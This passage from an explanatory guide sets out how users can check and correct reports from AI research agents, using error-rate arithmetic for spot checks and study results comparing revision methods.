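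Simpler checks, such as asking a system to review its own claims, can work when the sources are already at hand. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six AI systems received sets of papers and judged whether earlier work had already addressed a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of their 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26, but also 3 of the 12 correct ones.

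*ScientistCrew*, which writes research papers from experiments, has separate agents that audit citations and claims. In a test with planted errors, repeated three times, they caught every citation that pointed to the wrong paper and every claim that went beyond its evidence. They raised no false alarms about the untouched citations and two about the untouched claims. In one planted error, a sentence about robust loss functions cited a paper on loss correction, a different method of training on mislabelled data. The auditor explained what the cited paper proposed. Errors in real reports may be less clear-cut than planted ones.

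Any user can try a version of this by giving a chatbot one claim and the text of its source, then asking which words in the source support the claim. Asking for a list of problems is safer than asking for a new report, because a list leaves the original intact. In MR DRE, a general instruction to reflect and revise often damaged reports.

### Deciding which figures to check

Few users will check everything, and for a table of unfamiliar numbers, full checking can take as long as the agent saved. A little arithmetic shows what a partial check can do. Suppose a report has 30 figures and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, close to GPT-6 Astra's rate of right-number-wrong-account errors. The chance that at least one is wrong is:

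1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

So about four in five such reports contain an error. Now suppose that three of the 30 figures are wrong and the user checks ten at random. The check misses all three only if they are all among the 20 unchecked figures. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28) ≈ 0.72

The chance rises to 89% with 15 checks and 97% with 20. If only one figure is wrong, 10 checks find it just a third of the time.

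Ten random checks find, on average, one of the three wrong figures and leave the other two in the report. If errors are independent and the rate is 5%, the 20 unchecked figures have a 64% chance of containing at least one error, even when all ten checked figures are correct. In practice, though, ten correct figures would be some evidence that this report has a lower error rate than usual.

The calculation assumes that the user recognises every wrong figure they check. If they recognise only 60% of them, the chance of catching at least one of the three with ten random checks falls from 72% to about 49%. Reading the text around a number is therefore more useful than quickly searching for the number. To check the 18% figure for Kestwick, the user has to confirm the city, mode of transport, period and unit, and that the page is the right source.

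Random checks are good for judging a report as a whole. To protect a decision, it makes more sense to start with the figures that the conclusion depends on. This advice is an inference from the arithmetic. If the councillor's decision rests on five of the 30 figures, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of those five is wrong. Checking all five removes that risk, provided that the user recognises the errors. Five random checks across the report would cover, on average, fewer than one of those five figures.

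For the bus report, that means starting with the three fare cuts, because they determine which cities belong in the ranking, and then moving on to the changes in ridership. The councillor should also search separately for a larger cut elsewhere, such as Varrow's.

### Correcting the report

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the damage when an agent revises a report. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into an edit plan, a series of specific steps, and sent that to the agent. In the other, the research agent had no part in the revision. A separate model, Qwen3-30B, received the report and the feedback, and could use Google Search. These are the results on 75 questions when a user asked for one missing item, with changes in percentage points:

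| Agent (2025) | Method | Change in coverage | Break rate | Change in citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ordinary message | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| | Edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| | Separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | Ordinary message | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| | Edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| | Separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

Both methods turned a loss of coverage into a gain for OpenAI's agent, and the reviser cut the break rate by nearly two-thirds for both agents. But neither method fixed the citations in the OpenAI agent's reports. Sources supported 74.6% of the cited claims in those reports before revision and about 44% after the reviser's changes, which was lower than after an ordinary request to the original agent. A user who relies on the reviser therefore has to check the links again.

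Neither method lowered the break rate much for format changes. The OpenAI agent's fell from 19.1% to 14.5% with an edit plan and to 16.8% with the reviser, and DR Tulu's stayed between 12% and 13%. A user who only wants shorter paragraphs or a different order would do better to make the changes in a word processor, or to keep the original report for its facts.

Users can write an edit plan themselves. For the missing city, the plan might say to add a row for Dunmarch to the ridership table, add one sentence on Dunmarch to the conclusion, and leave every other figure, sentence and link unchanged. Users can also paste the report into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the same edits. This does not seem to require the most powerful system available, since Chen and colleagues used a fairly small open model as the reviser, but they did not test current commercial products in that role.

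MR DRE found that requesting several missing items in one message works better than requesting them one by one. The same probably applies to correcting wrong figures. Users should explain what is wrong with each figure, for example that it includes trams, and should not suggest a replacement that is only a guess.

Users can also save the old version of a report before asking for any change, then list its figures, links and main findings and look for each in the new version. This is more practical than comparing the two files line by line, which may not help because some agents rewrite almost every sentence. If something useful has disappeared, the user can copy it back with its citation.

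Small errors are best fixed by hand. To correct the 18%, the councillor can search the report for each place it appears, replace it with the 9% from the right page, and change the link. The councillor then has to reread the conclusions that relied on the old figure, because a search for the number won't find a sentence such as "ridership rose sharply". Editing by hand leaves the rest of the report, including Port Ellery's figure, unchanged. Another full run makes more sense when the research has gaps, such as a missing city or the wrong kind of source, because one round of feedback on such gaps clearly raised scores. A second round helped much less, so small faults that remain after the first are better left to a human editor.
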